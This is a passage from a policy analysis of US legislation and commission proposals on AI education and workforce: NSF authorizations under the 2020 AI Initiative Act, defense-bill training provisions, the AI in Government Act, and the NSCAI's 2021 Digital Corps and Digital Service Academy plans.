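Each amount is 5 percent higher than the one before it. The largest increase would have come in the first year. The Computing Research Association put the NSF's AI investment in fiscal 2020 at about $478 million, so full funding in fiscal 2021 would have added $390 million, a rise of more than 80 percent. By fiscal 2025, full funding would have reached 2.2 times the fiscal 2020 level.

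The total of about $4.8 billion often cited in accounts of what the Act did for AI education covers everything in section 5401, including research grants, access to computing, prize competitions and the pilot program for fast-moving topics. Congress reserved no share for subsection (e), set no minimum for schools and put no figure on the faculty grants or the centers. If appropriators had provided the full $868 million in fiscal 2021, the NSF could have spent a quarter of it on education without breaking any rule, or spent $5 million on a few education grants and argued that it had obeyed the order to award grants.

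The five amounts are identical to those in H.R. 6216, although Congress had since removed the student programs and added the faculty grants, the ethics fellowships and the pilot program. If the drafters had built the totals from the cost of each program, at least one would presumably have changed. The sums look like an overall target for AI at the NSF that grows at a steady rate, so they are poor evidence of what Congress thought AI education should cost.

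Some of the Act's workforce provisions have no authorized amount. Section 5401 authorizes money only for carrying out "this section", so that money does not cover the National Academies study or the research institutes, which are in other sections. The NSF had to pay for the study from its general budget. The Act also authorizes money for other agencies, about $391 million over five years for technical standards and $1.15 billion for the Department of Energy's research, but neither sum is mainly for education.

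Lawyers writing about the Act also confused authorization with appropriation. Inside Global Tech reported that Congress had "appropriated $400 million" for the standards work and that the law "allocates $4.8 billion" to the NSF, although the Act only authorizes those amounts. The Computing Research Association noted that H.R. 6216 was "just" an authorization bill that did not bind the appropriators. It was still hopeful, because appropriators had favored AI in recent budgets and had generally followed the amounts in an earlier authorization for quantum research. That was a reasonable basis for expecting research money but a weaker one for expecting money for teaching, since the appropriators could fund the AI total in full while the NSF spent nearly all of it on research.

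### The sunset and the definition of AI

Section 5101 ends the Initiative ten years after enactment, on 1 January 2031. H.R. 6216 had no sunset clause. The provision names only "the Initiative", so the NSF's education duties probably do not expire with it. H.R. 6216 began its section on the NSF with the words "As part of the Initiative, the Director", but the law cut the opening phrase. The U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence research and education* (2020) therefore starts the section with a lowercase "the" and a footnote reading "So in original." Without that phrase, the duty to fund AI education rests directly on the NSF's director, and section 5401 has no expiry date of its own apart from a five-year term for the pilot program.

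The authorized amounts ended much sooner, with fiscal 2025, on 30 September 2025. The Act still requires the NSF to award AI education grants but no longer specifies how much Congress may spend on them. Congress can continue to fund the grants without a current authorization.

The Act's definitions may be its most durable part. Section 5002 defines artificial intelligence as "a machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual surroundings, in pursuit of goals set by people. Such a system uses input from machines and people to perceive its surroundings, turns those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to work out options for information or action. The text is the same as in H.R. 6216, and its first sentence closely follows one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group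 of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019.

The Act defines AI by what a system does, whatever technique it uses. The definition covers spam filters, programs that recommend films and chatbots that write essays, and it needed no change when chatbots spread after 2022. This breadth is a problem for education grants, because a course on statistical prediction and a course on writing prompts for a chatbot can both count as AI education, and the statute gives the NSF no basis for choosing between them. Section 5002 defines eleven terms, including machine learning and K-12 education, but not AI education or AI literacy, so later bills had to supply their own definitions.

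Later laws and bills cite section 5002 to define AI, which saves drafters from debating the definition and keeps terms consistent across federal programs. An April 2026 bill from Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, would amend the 2020 definitions and add new ones. Its section on AI education at the NSF would also provide scholarships and fellowships in AI, a kind of student support that H.R. 6216 had proposed and the Initiative Act left out.

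## Laws on AI training for soldiers and civil servants, 2019 to January 2021

Congress left scholarships and fellowships for AI students out of the Initiative Act. It could raise skills more directly at the Department of Defense by ordering the department to train its roughly two million troops and civilians. Between December 2019 and January 2021, Congress gave instructions about the government's own staff in two defense bills and a spending law. Most of these instructions call for a strategy, a pilot program, new guidance or a headcount, and few require anyone to take a course.

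### The 2020 education strategy

Section 256 of the FY2020 NDAA, which Trump signed on 20 December 2019, gave the Secretary of Defense 270 days to send Congress a strategy for teaching service members about AI. The strategy had to include a curriculum that would give those in relevant occupations a basic knowledge of AI, including software coding, military uses and ethics. The section set no start date for the training, but it required the department to write an implementation plan showing which military jobs would get the training, how long it would last, whether it would come in basic training or later, and how the department would judge the results.

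The Department of Defense (2020) delivered the strategy through its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office that coordinated its AI work at the time. The strategy goes further than the law required by covering civilian employees as well as service members. It sorts them into six categories, called archetypes, based on what they do with AI, regardless of rank or job title.

| Archetype | Who belongs to it | What they mainly need to learn |
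|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Senior officers and officials who set policy and doctrine | What AI can do, its risks, and when to allow its use |
| Drive AI | Managers who decide which AI tools the department develops or buys | How to plan, buy and oversee AI projects |
| Create AI | Engineers and data scientists who build the tools | Advanced technical skills |
| Embed AI | Specialists who fit the tools into working systems and keep them running | Data handling, deployment and maintenance |
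| Facilitate AI | Product managers and others who link developers to users | How to turn a user's problem into a workable design |
| Employ AI | Everyone who uses the finished tools | The basics, including when to distrust a result |

Nearly everyone in the department would eventually belong to the last group, while the engineers might number in the thousands. The department therefore planned online courses for the large groups and longer, more intensive teaching for specialists. It also planned to use university and commercial courses alongside its own schools, so that it would not have to write every course itself.

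Sorting people into archetypes by how they use AI makes sense for designing courses. An admiral and a procurement officer both need to know something about machine learning, but the admiral doesn't need a lesson on contract terms. But the armed forces assign and promote people by occupational specialty, and the archetypes cut across specialties, so a personnel office could not search its records for everyone in the Embed AI group.

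The Defense Department already attaches a two-digit function code to every post, and many of these codes are outdated or little used. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed reusing them to mark the archetypes, but warned that a method that suits one service may not suit another. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office found that the department had still not defined its AI workforce.

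In the strategy, the department also justified its spending on AI education by saying it would serve military needs while "simultaneously increasing the U.S. national AI workforce capacity". That is plausible, since many service members leave after a few years and take their skills to civilian employers. But each departure is a loss for the department, and private companies will pay more for graduates of better courses. Teaching soldiers about AI without giving them a reason to stay would mostly benefit other employers, and Congress took up that problem in the next defense bill.

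### What the Commission proposed in 2020

The Commission concluded in its first interim report, in November 2019, that both the military and the civilian workforce faced a major deficit in AI knowledge. It published recommendations every quarter of 2020, rather than waiting for its final report, so that they would reach Congress while the committees were writing that year's bills.

The Commission published the first set in March 2020 in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), with draft legislative language attached. The workforce proposals deal with hiring as much as with teaching. Without better hiring, baseline knowledge, recruitment and exchanges with industry, the commissioners wrote, "we will struggle to accomplish any significant AI progress." Several proposals would remove obstacles. For instance, hiring offices would look at samples of an applicant's work, not only a résumé,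 and recruits would have somewhere to work while waiting for a security clearance. Other proposals for current personnel include mandatory AI training, rewards for taking courses on their own initiative, and incentives for programming skill.

The Commission expected the Defense Department to pay for most of its defense proposals by moving money within the existing total for fiscal 2021, and it reserved its requests for real increases for civilian agencies. That made the proposals easier for the armed services committees to accept, but a general who wanted an AI course for a unit would have to take the money from something else.

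In the second quarter the Commission proposed a reserve corps of technical experts and a government academy for digital staff. Both went well beyond the existing personnel system and became part of its 2021 plan. In October the Commission returned to current staff in its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). It argued that the government's technical staff, organizational leaders, junior leaders, policy experts and buyers needed better knowledge of AI, and that present efforts were "helpful, but insufficient".

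Some of the October proposals would simply have kept existing courses going. The Commission wanted Congress to sustain the Naval Community College, which was to enroll 40,000 people in entirely online courses. It also put figures on four smaller programs:

| Program | Amount the Commission proposed |
|---|---|
| Army AI Task Force's training in AI and data science | $5 million in fiscal 2022, then $6 million a year |
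| Air Force Digital University | $10 million |
| Air Force Computer Language Initiative, for coding skills | $10 million |
| Air Force and MIT AI Accelerator | $15 million in fiscal 2021 |

The initial amounts total $40 million, about one dollar for every 18,000 in the $731.6 billion that the FY2021 NDAA authorized. The accelerator's share would have come from the research budget, so the amount for teaching was even smaller. The Commission addressed these requests to the appropriators because the defense bill could not supply the money. The requests also came late for that bill, since both chambers had passed their versions in July. Any match between the October report and the FY2021 law must therefore have come from the conferees or from ideas the Commission had proposed earlier.

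### From the March memo to the law

The March proposals advanced much more easily. Stefanik and Langevin offered their packages in committee about three months after the memo appeared. As a result, the House bill, as printed in the Congressional Record, has a subtitle on emerging technology and AI with sections on training for human resources staff, unclassified workspaces and electronic portfolios.

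The conferees then renumbered the sections. Section 241 of the House bill creates a steering committee on emerging technology, but in the enacted law the committee is in section 236, and section 241 deals with programming skill. Section numbers in summaries written in the summer of 2020 will probably lead to the wrong provision in the law. The table gives the enacted numbers.

| What the Commission proposed in March 2020 | Section of the FY2021 NDAA | What Congress enacted |
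|---|---|---|
| Incentives for programming proficiency | 241 | Tests, records and rewards |
| An AI literacy course for human resources staff | 246 | Training in best practices for technical hiring |
| Hiring by portfolio | 247 | A pilot program |
| Incentives for self-directed AI courses | 248 | A pilot program covering advanced technologies |
| Part-time work for professors in government laboratories | 249 | Part-time and fixed-term jobs for faculty and students |
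| Computational thinking in the military entrance test | 594 | A separate supplementary test |
| More unclassified workspaces | 1101 | A department policy |
| More partnership with industry | 1102 | Broader programs for exchanging staff |
| More responsibility for managers and leaders in hiring | 1751 | A review of hiring guidance |

The conferees seem to have cared less about AI in particular than the Commission did. The House bill called for training human resources staff "in artificial intelligence and related topics", but the enacted section 246 concerns best practices for the technical workforce. The AI literacy course that the Commission proposed would help a recruiter tell whether an applicant's experience with neural networks is relevant to a job. Training in best practices may be more useful to a hiring office, since it could teach the recruiter which legal shortcut gets that applicant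 hired within a month. The section on self-directed courses also changed, from AI to advanced technologies in general.

Section 594 addresses the Commission's proposal on recruits. Applicants to the armed forces take the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a group of tests that helps decide whether they can enlist and which jobs are open to them. The Commission wanted the battery to include computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could follow. Congress instead gave the Defense Department a year to create a separate test to accompany the battery, covering skills such as recognizing patterns and devising algorithms. A separate test is easier to introduce because it leaves the existing scores and enlistment standards unchanged, but it has less effect because the section does not say which applicants must take it or how the services should use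 the results.

The March memo also called for mandatory AI training, but no section of the FY2021 NDAA requires it for the armed forces at large. The act has no training provision specifically for senior leaders either, although the October report had named organizational leaders among those who needed better AI knowledge. Senior leaders were only a category in the department's strategy until Congress ordered executive education for them in the FY2022 NDAA.

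### Tests and pay for coders

Section 241, the most detailed of the new provisions, treats coding somewhat like a foreign language. The armed forces have long tested language skills, recorded the scores, used them in making assignments and paid extra for proficiency. The section, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 241*, a page in a Georgetown database of AI laws, required the Secretary of Defense to set up the same system for programming and AI skills by 1 January 2023.

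The department must first set up tests based on existing civilian certification programs. The tests must include hands-on coding and measure competence with machine learning tools "in a manner similar to" the Defense Language Proficiency Test. The department must then record the results and consider them when it assigns people. Finally, it must reward those who do well and make their skills available, with measures that include incentive pay and retention bonuses.

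For example, a supply sergeant might have taught herself to program at home. Before section 241, her commander might have known this, but an office in another state looking for programmers would not have. With a test score in her record, that office could find her, and the pay would give her some reason to stay in uniform. Section 241 is the best answer in the 2020 laws to the problem of training people who then leave for other employers, because it rewards a skill wherever the person acquired it.

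The comparison with languages has limits because a test of machine learning tools needs frequent rewriting, while a ten-year-old Spanish test would still be fair. The section also favors people who write code. An officer who judges AI products well, or knows when to overrule one, may be as valuable but could score badly on a coding exercise.

Civilian employees can receive a separate payment under the same section, which added section 1596c to the part of the federal code on the armed forces, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The Secretary may pay up to 20 percent on top of basic pay to an employee who is proficient in a needed programming language and uses it at work. But the payment is at the Secretary's "sole and exclusive discretion", so the department could comply with the law without ever paying it, as long as it had some other system of rewards.

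Section 241, which orders AI competency tests, is easy to overlook. Stanford HAI says its summary of the law covers every provision related to AI, but the summary skips from the steering committee in section 236 to the hiring guidance in section 1751, omitting section 241 and the other training sections that follow it.

### Hiring guidance

Section 1751 is far from the others, in a title mostly about cyberspace. It deals with direct hiring, which lets an agency appoint someone without the usual competitive rating and ranking of all applicants. The department already had this power for some technical jobs, and the section is meant to get managers to use it.

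According to ETO AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XVII, Section 1751*, the Secretary had 180 days, until 30 June 2021, to review the existing guidance. Any new guidance had to tell hiring offices to use direct hiring as much as practicable for AI, data science and software staff. It also had to give panels of subject experts priority over human resources staff in judging applicants, and to encourage portfolios and referral bonuses. The aim was to make leaders more responsible for hiring results, which closely follows the Commission's proposal.

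The Secretary must review the guidance but has to issue a new version only "where beneficial". Congress also asked for a report on hiring times and the quality of new staff, due one year after the department issued the guidance. If the Secretary decided that new guidance would not help, the year would have no start date, and Congress would have no clear right to the report.

### Counting the Commission's successes

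Some accounts say the FY2021 NDAA adopted 17 of the Commission's recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Conference Report Summary for the Fiscal Year 2021 National Defense Authorization Act* lists nine. Six concern the workforce, and the other three concern the steering committee, the supply of microchips, and an assessment of whether the department can buy ethically developed AI.

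The list omits sections 241, 594 and 1751, and adding them brings the total to twelve. The new reporting line for the JAIC's director makes a thirteenth if partial matches count, since the Commission first wanted the director to report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress chose the deputy secretary. The Initiative Act's task force on shared computing power for researchers is a fourteenth. Splitting some sections into parts, or including provisions that only resemble the Commission's advice, could raise the number further. "At least a dozen" is therefore a safer description than 17.

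These totals are a poor measure of how far Congress went, because a recommendation that became a pilot program counts the same as one that became a permanent duty. In the House debate of 8 December 2020, printed in the Congressional Record, a member said only that the bill implemented "a number of the provisions" from a board led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The member called it a defense policy board, but it was the Commission.

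### The AI in Government Act of 2020

A provision for civil servants outside the Pentagon became law five days before the FY2021 NDAA. On 27 December 2020 Trump signed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, which funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year and included the AI in Government Act of 2020 among many unrelated measures. The House had passed an earlier version of the AI act, sponsored by the California Democrat Jerry McNerney, as a separate bill in September.

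Most of the Act concerns how agencies use AI. It set up an AI Center of Excellence for five years in the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying and property, and it ordered the White House budget office to issue guidance to agencies. Section 105 deals with staff and gives four tasks to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency:

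1. Identify the key skills and competencies for positions related to AI.
2. Create an occupational series for jobs whose main duties relate to AI, or update an existing one.
3. Estimate, "to the extent appropriate", how many employees each agency has in positions related to AI.
4. Use that estimate to forecast how many each agency will need in two years and in five years.

OPM had until late April 2021 (120 days) to send Congress a plan with a timeline, and until late June 2022 (18 months) to finish the tasks.

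An occupational series is a numbered category of federal job, and it affects who can apply. In 2020 an agency hiring a machine learning engineer might have used the computer science series, 1550, or the information technology series, 2210. Series 1550 requires a bachelor's degree in computer science, or a bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science, including calculus. It could therefore exclude a gifted programmer who never went to college. Series 2210 requires no degree but also covers people who run help desks and office networks, which could make the right candidate hard to find among hundreds of network administrators. A series for AI work would give agencies a common standard and let OPM count the people in it.

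Each task relies on the one before. OPM can't decide which jobs belong in the series until it knows which skills define them, and it can't forecast growth without a starting number. The third task, the estimate, is the weak point because it is the only one with the qualifying phrase. If OPM judged that an estimate was not appropriate, it would still have to give Congress a forecast based on that estimate.

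The Act orders no agency to train or hire anyone, and although Congress passed it in a spending law, section 105 gives OPM no dedicated money for the work. The Act is still a sensible first step, since an agency that does not know how many AI specialists it has would struggle to estimate how many it needs to train. Executive Order 13960 on the government's use of AI, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020, had already required OPM to list the programs that move staff temporarily between workplaces and work out how those programs could bring more AI expertise into government.

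The two laws also define AI differently. The AI in Government Act uses the definition in section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA, which lists several kinds of system, including those that can learn from experience and those that act or think like a human. The Initiative Act uses a shorter definition in its own section 5002. Within a single week, Congress told the NSF to teach AI under one definition and OPM to count AI workers under the other. Most jobs would fit both, but the difference could matter in some cases, such as an employee who maintains a simple prediction formula that does not learn.

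## The AI commission's 2021 plan for technical staff in government

The laws of 2019 and 2020 mostly directed agencies to count, test and train their existing staff. In its final report, published on 1 March 2021, the Commission asked for much more, including a new federal university for civil servants. The report's sixteen chapters are accompanied by "Blueprints for Action", which break the proposals into steps for Congress and the agencies. Chapter 6 covers technical staff in government, and Chapters 2 and 3 cover the armed forces, including what soldiers and commanders need to learn.

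### The commissioners and their employers

Members of Congress chose all but three of the commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose those three, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, was the chair and Bob Work was vice chair. The other commissioners included Mignon Clyburn, who had spent nine years on the Federal Communications Commission; Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who had been the first head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed investment firm; and José-Marie Griffiths, who ran Dakota State University.

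Four commissioners worked for companies that sell cloud computing to the government: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Doubleday (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI approves final report*, described the members as largely technology executives. The commissioners recommended that the government spend far more on AI, and some of that money would probably go to their employers.

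Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. The Commission approved the report as a whole unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The choice of chapters makes sense because chapter 2 covers the Pentagon's shared digital infrastructure and chapter 11 proposes a national research infrastructure that includes cloud computing. But abstaining from the final vote was a limited safeguard, since Moore had led the Commission's work on research and development, the subject of chapter 11, and had presumably helped to shape that chapter.

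The conflict is less direct in chapter 6. The commissioners rejected the argument that the government should manage projects and data but outsource all software development, although outsourcing would have suited technology companies. But those companies also benefit when officials understand what they are buying. Schmidt told Congress that many software firms wanted to work with the Pentagon but could not find a buyer there. He also said that he no longer worked at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but still owned a large amount of its stock.

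### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, objected to the Commission's secrecy and sued in federal court on 27 September 2019. Its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request an agency's existing records, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers.

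In December 2019, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden refused to dismiss EPIC's claim for records, and the Commission began releasing them in January. On 1 June 2020, in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), he ruled that the open-meetings law also applied. The commissioners had to meet in public because they were not federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020). The Commission then called its first public plenary meeting for 20 July, according to EPIC (2020).

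The ruling came too late to open the early work, as the Commission had already published its first interim report and the March 2020 memo. It did affect the final report, which the commissioners approved in a public online session. The two sides settled in July 2021, and EPIC (2021) counted the case as a success because it had forced the Commission to hold public meetings. In their *Joint Written Testimony* (2021) to Congress in March 2021, Schmidt, Work, Clyburn and Louie wrote that the Commission had "operated in a transparent manner" for two years, but didn't mention that a court had ordered some of the transparency.

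### "AI-ready by 2025"

The Commission wanted the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Four commissioners explained the goal at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Commissioner Robert Work defined it as having the foundation in place to use AI widely across the armed forces. According to the written testimony, that foundation consists of a common digital infrastructure, a "digitally-literate workforce", and quicker ways of buying, budgeting and overseeing technology.

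For people, being AI-ready therefore meant basic knowledge across the whole force. Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington State, cited the report's wording on "baseline digital literacy" for those who fight. He said everyone in the department should have some AI education, even if few write software, and Clyburn agreed.

The phrase is hard to turn into a test because it does not specify what a truck driver or a colonel would have to know. Work wanted the department to set performance goals for AI readiness by the end of fiscal 2021. That gave the Pentagon about six months to write the standard Congress would use to judge it four years later.

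### What troops and commanders would learn

Clyburn set out two training proposals at the hearing. The armed forces would add AI to the courses future officers take before commissioning, to entry-level training for junior officers, and to training for junior and senior sergeants and petty officers. These junior leaders would learn how to work alongside machines and "when to trust machine outputs". For example, a lieutenant may never need to know how a program recognizes vehicles in drone footage, but must know that it could fail in snow if its developers trained it on pictures of deserts.

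The Commission relied on incentives for senior officers. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 pushed ambitious officers to serve in posts shared between the armed services by making it count toward promotion. Clyburn wanted Congress to take a similar approach to technology by requiring the department to create a certification in emerging technology for critical posts. Officers could earn it through courses, commercial certificates, fellowships in companies or universities, or work in less critical technology posts.

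Louie argued for training senior officers, whom the FY2021 NDAA had left out. He told the hearing that many junior officers were leaving because their superiors didn't understand what AI could do. A certificate might not change that if officers treated it as a formality. Work thought experience mattered more, and expected commanders to adopt AI faster once they had seen enough working applications to trust them. He wanted AI development teams in the regional commands, like those he and Schmidt had seen at Special Operations Command.

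### A Digital Corps for specialists

Schmidt told the hearing about a brilliant young man who analyzed cyberattacks for the government. When Schmidt asked about his career path, the man said he was moving to a nontechnical position the following week as part of his rotation. Rotation gives future commanders broad experience, but it can waste a specialist's skills. Clyburn said that many of the experts the commissioners interviewed at the start had since left government because they could not keep working on AI.

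In *Technical Talent in Government*, its summary of chapter 6, the Commission proposed that departments and some agencies each create a Digital Corps. The model is the Army's Medical Corps, which has its own personnel rules because doctors don't fit the Army's usual way of managing careers. A Digital Corps would recruit and train specialists, set standards for their qualifications, move them in and out of technical posts and manage their careers. The department would create the posts and direct the work. For example, a supply command would direct a data scientist's daily work, but the corps would decide on her next post, so a commander could not reassign her as an office manager.

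The corps is a way of organizing staff and has no service obligation of its own. The summary gives no size or budget for it. The Commission also called for matching career fields, with separate tracks for managers and specialists. The armed forces would create them for software development, data science and AI. Civilian agencies would get new occupational series in those three subjects, plus software engineering and knowledge management. In 2020 Congress had asked for an occupational series for AI alone. Clyburn called career fields the most critical of her four priorities for the AI workforce, ahead of the better-known academy.

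The name "Digital Corps" has caused confusion. VentureBeat described the Digital Corps as a way to hire temporary or short-term talent, which fits the Commission's reserve better. *The Digital Corps* (Sinai and Kuang, 2020), published three months before the final report, used the same name for a two-year fellowship for young technologists.

### A civilian reserve

The National Reserve Digital Corps would let people with jobs elsewhere work part-time for the government. Members would serve at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers in an agency's Digital Corps. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, explained that the 38 days consist of two days a month, as in the National Guard, and two weeks a year at a military exercise, where members would look for uses of machine learning. Members would be "special government employees", a legal category for people who work for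 the government for no more than 130 days a year.

The reserve was also a scholarship program. Work told the hearing that anyone could apply and get a "full ride" through college, as in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which pays for students' degrees at ordinary universities in return for military service. Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported in July 2020 that members could receive up to $50,000 to help with tuition. According to MeriTalk, members would make a five-year commitment.

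On those terms, a member would owe 190 days, less than one year of full-time work. That is generous for a degree, and the value to the government would depend heavily on how well agencies used each visit. A reservist who comes in two days a month can teach a class, review a contract or spot a badly designed project, but can hardly build and maintain a system. The Commission conceded that part-time staff cannot replace full-time employees.

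### The Digital Service Academy

The largest proposal was the United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university that would grant degrees in AI, software engineering, electrical engineering, computational biology and similar subjects. It would be modeled on the five military academies, but its graduates would be civilians and could work in any federal department. Students would pay no tuition and in return would owe five years in the civil service.

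When the Commission presented its final report, Federal News Network reported that the first class would have about 500 students and would start three to five years after Congress authorized the academy. Students would begin the security clearance process at least two years before graduating. Graduates would start at grade GS-7 of the government's General Schedule pay scale and could reach GS-11 during their five years. The July 2020 version of the plan put the cost of setting up the academy at $40 million over two years, according to Federal News Network. That sum does not include the running costs of a university that might eventually have 2,000 students.

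A new independent agency would manage the academy, with both public and private money. A board from several departments would decide which skills the government needed, with advice from technology leaders in companies and universities. Schmidt told the hearing that several universities had offered to help set up the academy. He expected it to be "very good economically" because graduates would serve for five years. But they would draw a normal salary during those years, so the government would recover its costs only if it would otherwise have paid more for their work, for instance to contractors.

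The commissioners considered a cheaper design that would use a network of existing universities, but Griffiths said they concluded it would overlap with CyberCorps, a scholarship-for-service program in cybersecurity. They also wanted a "leadership culture", which they believed a single institution could develop and a network could not. That is the best argument for a new campus, but it is hard to test in advance. The military academies have a strong shared culture, but ROTC produces more new officers than they do.

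### Whether the government lacks people or tools

The Commission based all of these proposals on the claim that the side with the best talent, not the best technology, will win the AI competition. It called the shortage of digital talent the greatest obstacle to being AI-ready by 2025. Clyburn said that this shortage had come up repeatedly in interviews with hundreds of officials, according to The Well News' *NSCAI Urges Creation of US Digital Service Academy, Digital Reserve Corps*.

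The argument about contractors is convincing, because an agency that relies only on them for digital expertise will eventually not understand the technology well enough to decide what to buy or to notice when it has bought something bad. Some officials who manage federal technology made a related point to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. They advised against outsourcing sensitive tasks such as data security and risk management, according to GAO's *Digital Services* (2021).

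The national statistics are weaker evidence. The Commission cited figures from Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools, showing more than 430,000 open computing jobs in 2020 and 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. But many people without a computer science degree fill such jobs, and experienced workers move between them, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure the shortage of workers. Schmidt told the hearing that computer science had become the largest major at virtually every university he had studied, and that these graduates were going to private companies because companies let them work on the subject. On his account, the country is producing many of the people the government needs, but the government is failing to attract them.

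The commissioners concluded that the biggest obstacle to recruiting was the perception, "and too often the reality", that technical staff in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. They therefore also asked for better software, data sets and computing infrastructure. One official told GAO about an agency that hired people for AI work before its projects and technical environment were ready. Most of them left because they had too little relevant work. More recruits could not have solved that agency's problem, whether it hired them directly or received them from a Digital Corps.

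### Speed and size

Elise Stefanik supported the academy but saw a problem with its timing. Clyburn had said that the first class would take up to seven years to graduate. Even if Congress had authorized the academy at once, the first graduates would have started work around 2028, three years after the Commission's deadline. Work had told reporters at the launch that the government could act on the academy right away and that it would help meet that deadline. At the hearing he was more realistic, saying that the department could be ready by 2025 by finding the coders already in its ranks and giving them software work.

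Mike Rogers of Alabama, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, asked about scholarships at existing universities in the meantime. Clyburn favored expanding CyberCorps and similar programs, and said two-year colleges could help. Louie said that not every job needs a degree and that certificates could qualify enlisted troops. It is unclear why the government needed an academy if these routes were faster. Clyburn had argued in September 2020, as MeriTalk reported, that existing programs would not bring in enough people. But Congress could have enlarged those programs, and each extra scholarship would have produced a graduate without a new campus.

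The academy would also have been small compared with the need. One official told GAO that a single agency had more than 2,000 vacancies requiring digital skills, about as many as the academy would graduate in four years. The GAO participants were not opposed to an academy, but some thought master's degrees might suit agencies better than undergraduate ones, because agencies need people who can lead projects.

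A short fellowship is quicker to start, but it can stay small. The government created a U.S. Digital Corps for early-career technologists, an idea Kuang had proposed with Sinai. Kuang's *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (2026) reports that the program graduated 71 fellows that summer, its largest class, and that 87 percent of them, about 62 people, went on to full-time jobs in government. This is encouraging evidence that young technologists will stay, although the number is far below the thousands of recruits that Sinai and Kuang had thought possible.

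### Hiring rules and pay

The commissioners knew that federal hiring was slow, and chapter 6 includes proposals to speed it up and to open recruiting offices for digital talent. Some critics disagreed with them about what to fix first. In October 2021, GAO met with 15 people, most of them officials in charge of technology or data, to discuss an academy. One said that a recent leadership appointment had taken 19 months and that hiring a new employee took nine months on average, which is longer than most graduates with an offer from a company would wait.

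The academy would have avoided part of this delay, since students would have started their clearances and found their jobs before graduating. It would not have changed the limits on staff numbers that the White House budget office uses to manage agencies. An agency at its limit could not hire a graduate even if it had the money, and would have to use contractors. At the hearing, Schmidt suggested a remedy that needs no new university. Because agencies replace a share of their staff every year, the government could require that a certain percentage of new hires have a scientific or technical background.

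Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, asked whether graduates would leave for private companies after their five years. Schmidt replied that the people he had met at the Pentagon had left mainly because they could do more interesting work elsewhere, not for money. The Commission took the same view, based on its staff's conversations in 2019 with the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group that Schmidt chaired at the time, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists at the Pentagon. Both groups were well placed to know, but the sample was small and close to the Commission's chair.

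The GAO participants gave more weight to pay. They described federal salaries as uncompetitive, and one said that staff on temporary contracts left for better-paid jobs in industry when their terms ended. Two said that digital staff started at GS-9 or above. In 2021, GS-9 paid between $46,083 and $59,907 before local adjustments. Academy graduates would have started two grades below GS-9. The service obligation would have kept them in government for five years, but it could have removed the government's main reason to raise their pay.

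Some technical staff probably leave because the work is dull and others leave for money, and neither reason favors starting with an academy. The Digital Corps and the career fields would do more to keep people who are bored, and agencies need better pay scales to keep those who leave for money. In January 2026, the Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* still named federal hiring mechanisms as the challenge in finding technical talent.

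## The AI commission's 2021 plan for schools, universities and immigration

The academy and the Digital Corps would have competed with private employers for much the same graduates. In chapter 10 of the final report, the commissioners proposed to increase the number of skilled people by teaching more Americans and letting more foreign specialists stay. Their main education proposal, a second National Defense Education Act (NDEA II), takes its name and much of its justification from the law that Congress passed after Sputnik. The chapter's blueprint, *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action*, sets out the steps for Congress, the states and federal agencies.

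### The 1958 act

Between 1947 and 1957 Congress tried several times to pass general federal aid to education and failed each time. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott presented their 1958 bill as a limited investment in national security. Sputnik helped, but the Eisenhower administration was already working on science teaching and unequal access to education before the launch, according to *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, a historical study.

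The act became law on 2 September 1958, eleven months after Sputnik. In the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), members declared that the nation's security required them to develop the "mental resources and technical skills" of the young. They then offered money for four years, in several forms:

- **Student loans.** Congress authorized $295 million for loan funds at colleges, which had to add at least one dollar for every nine from the government. A student could borrow up to $1,000 a year at 3 percent interest. The government canceled 10 percent of the debt for each year that the borrower taught in a public school, up to half of the total.
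- **School equipment.** States could receive $70 million a year for laboratory equipment and materials in science, mathematics and foreign languages, usually on condition that they paid half the cost. The money could not buy textbooks.
- **Graduate fellowships.** The government could award 5,500 over the four years, with preference for people who wanted to teach in colleges.
- **Testing and counseling.** States received help to identify able pupils in secondary schools and steer them toward college.

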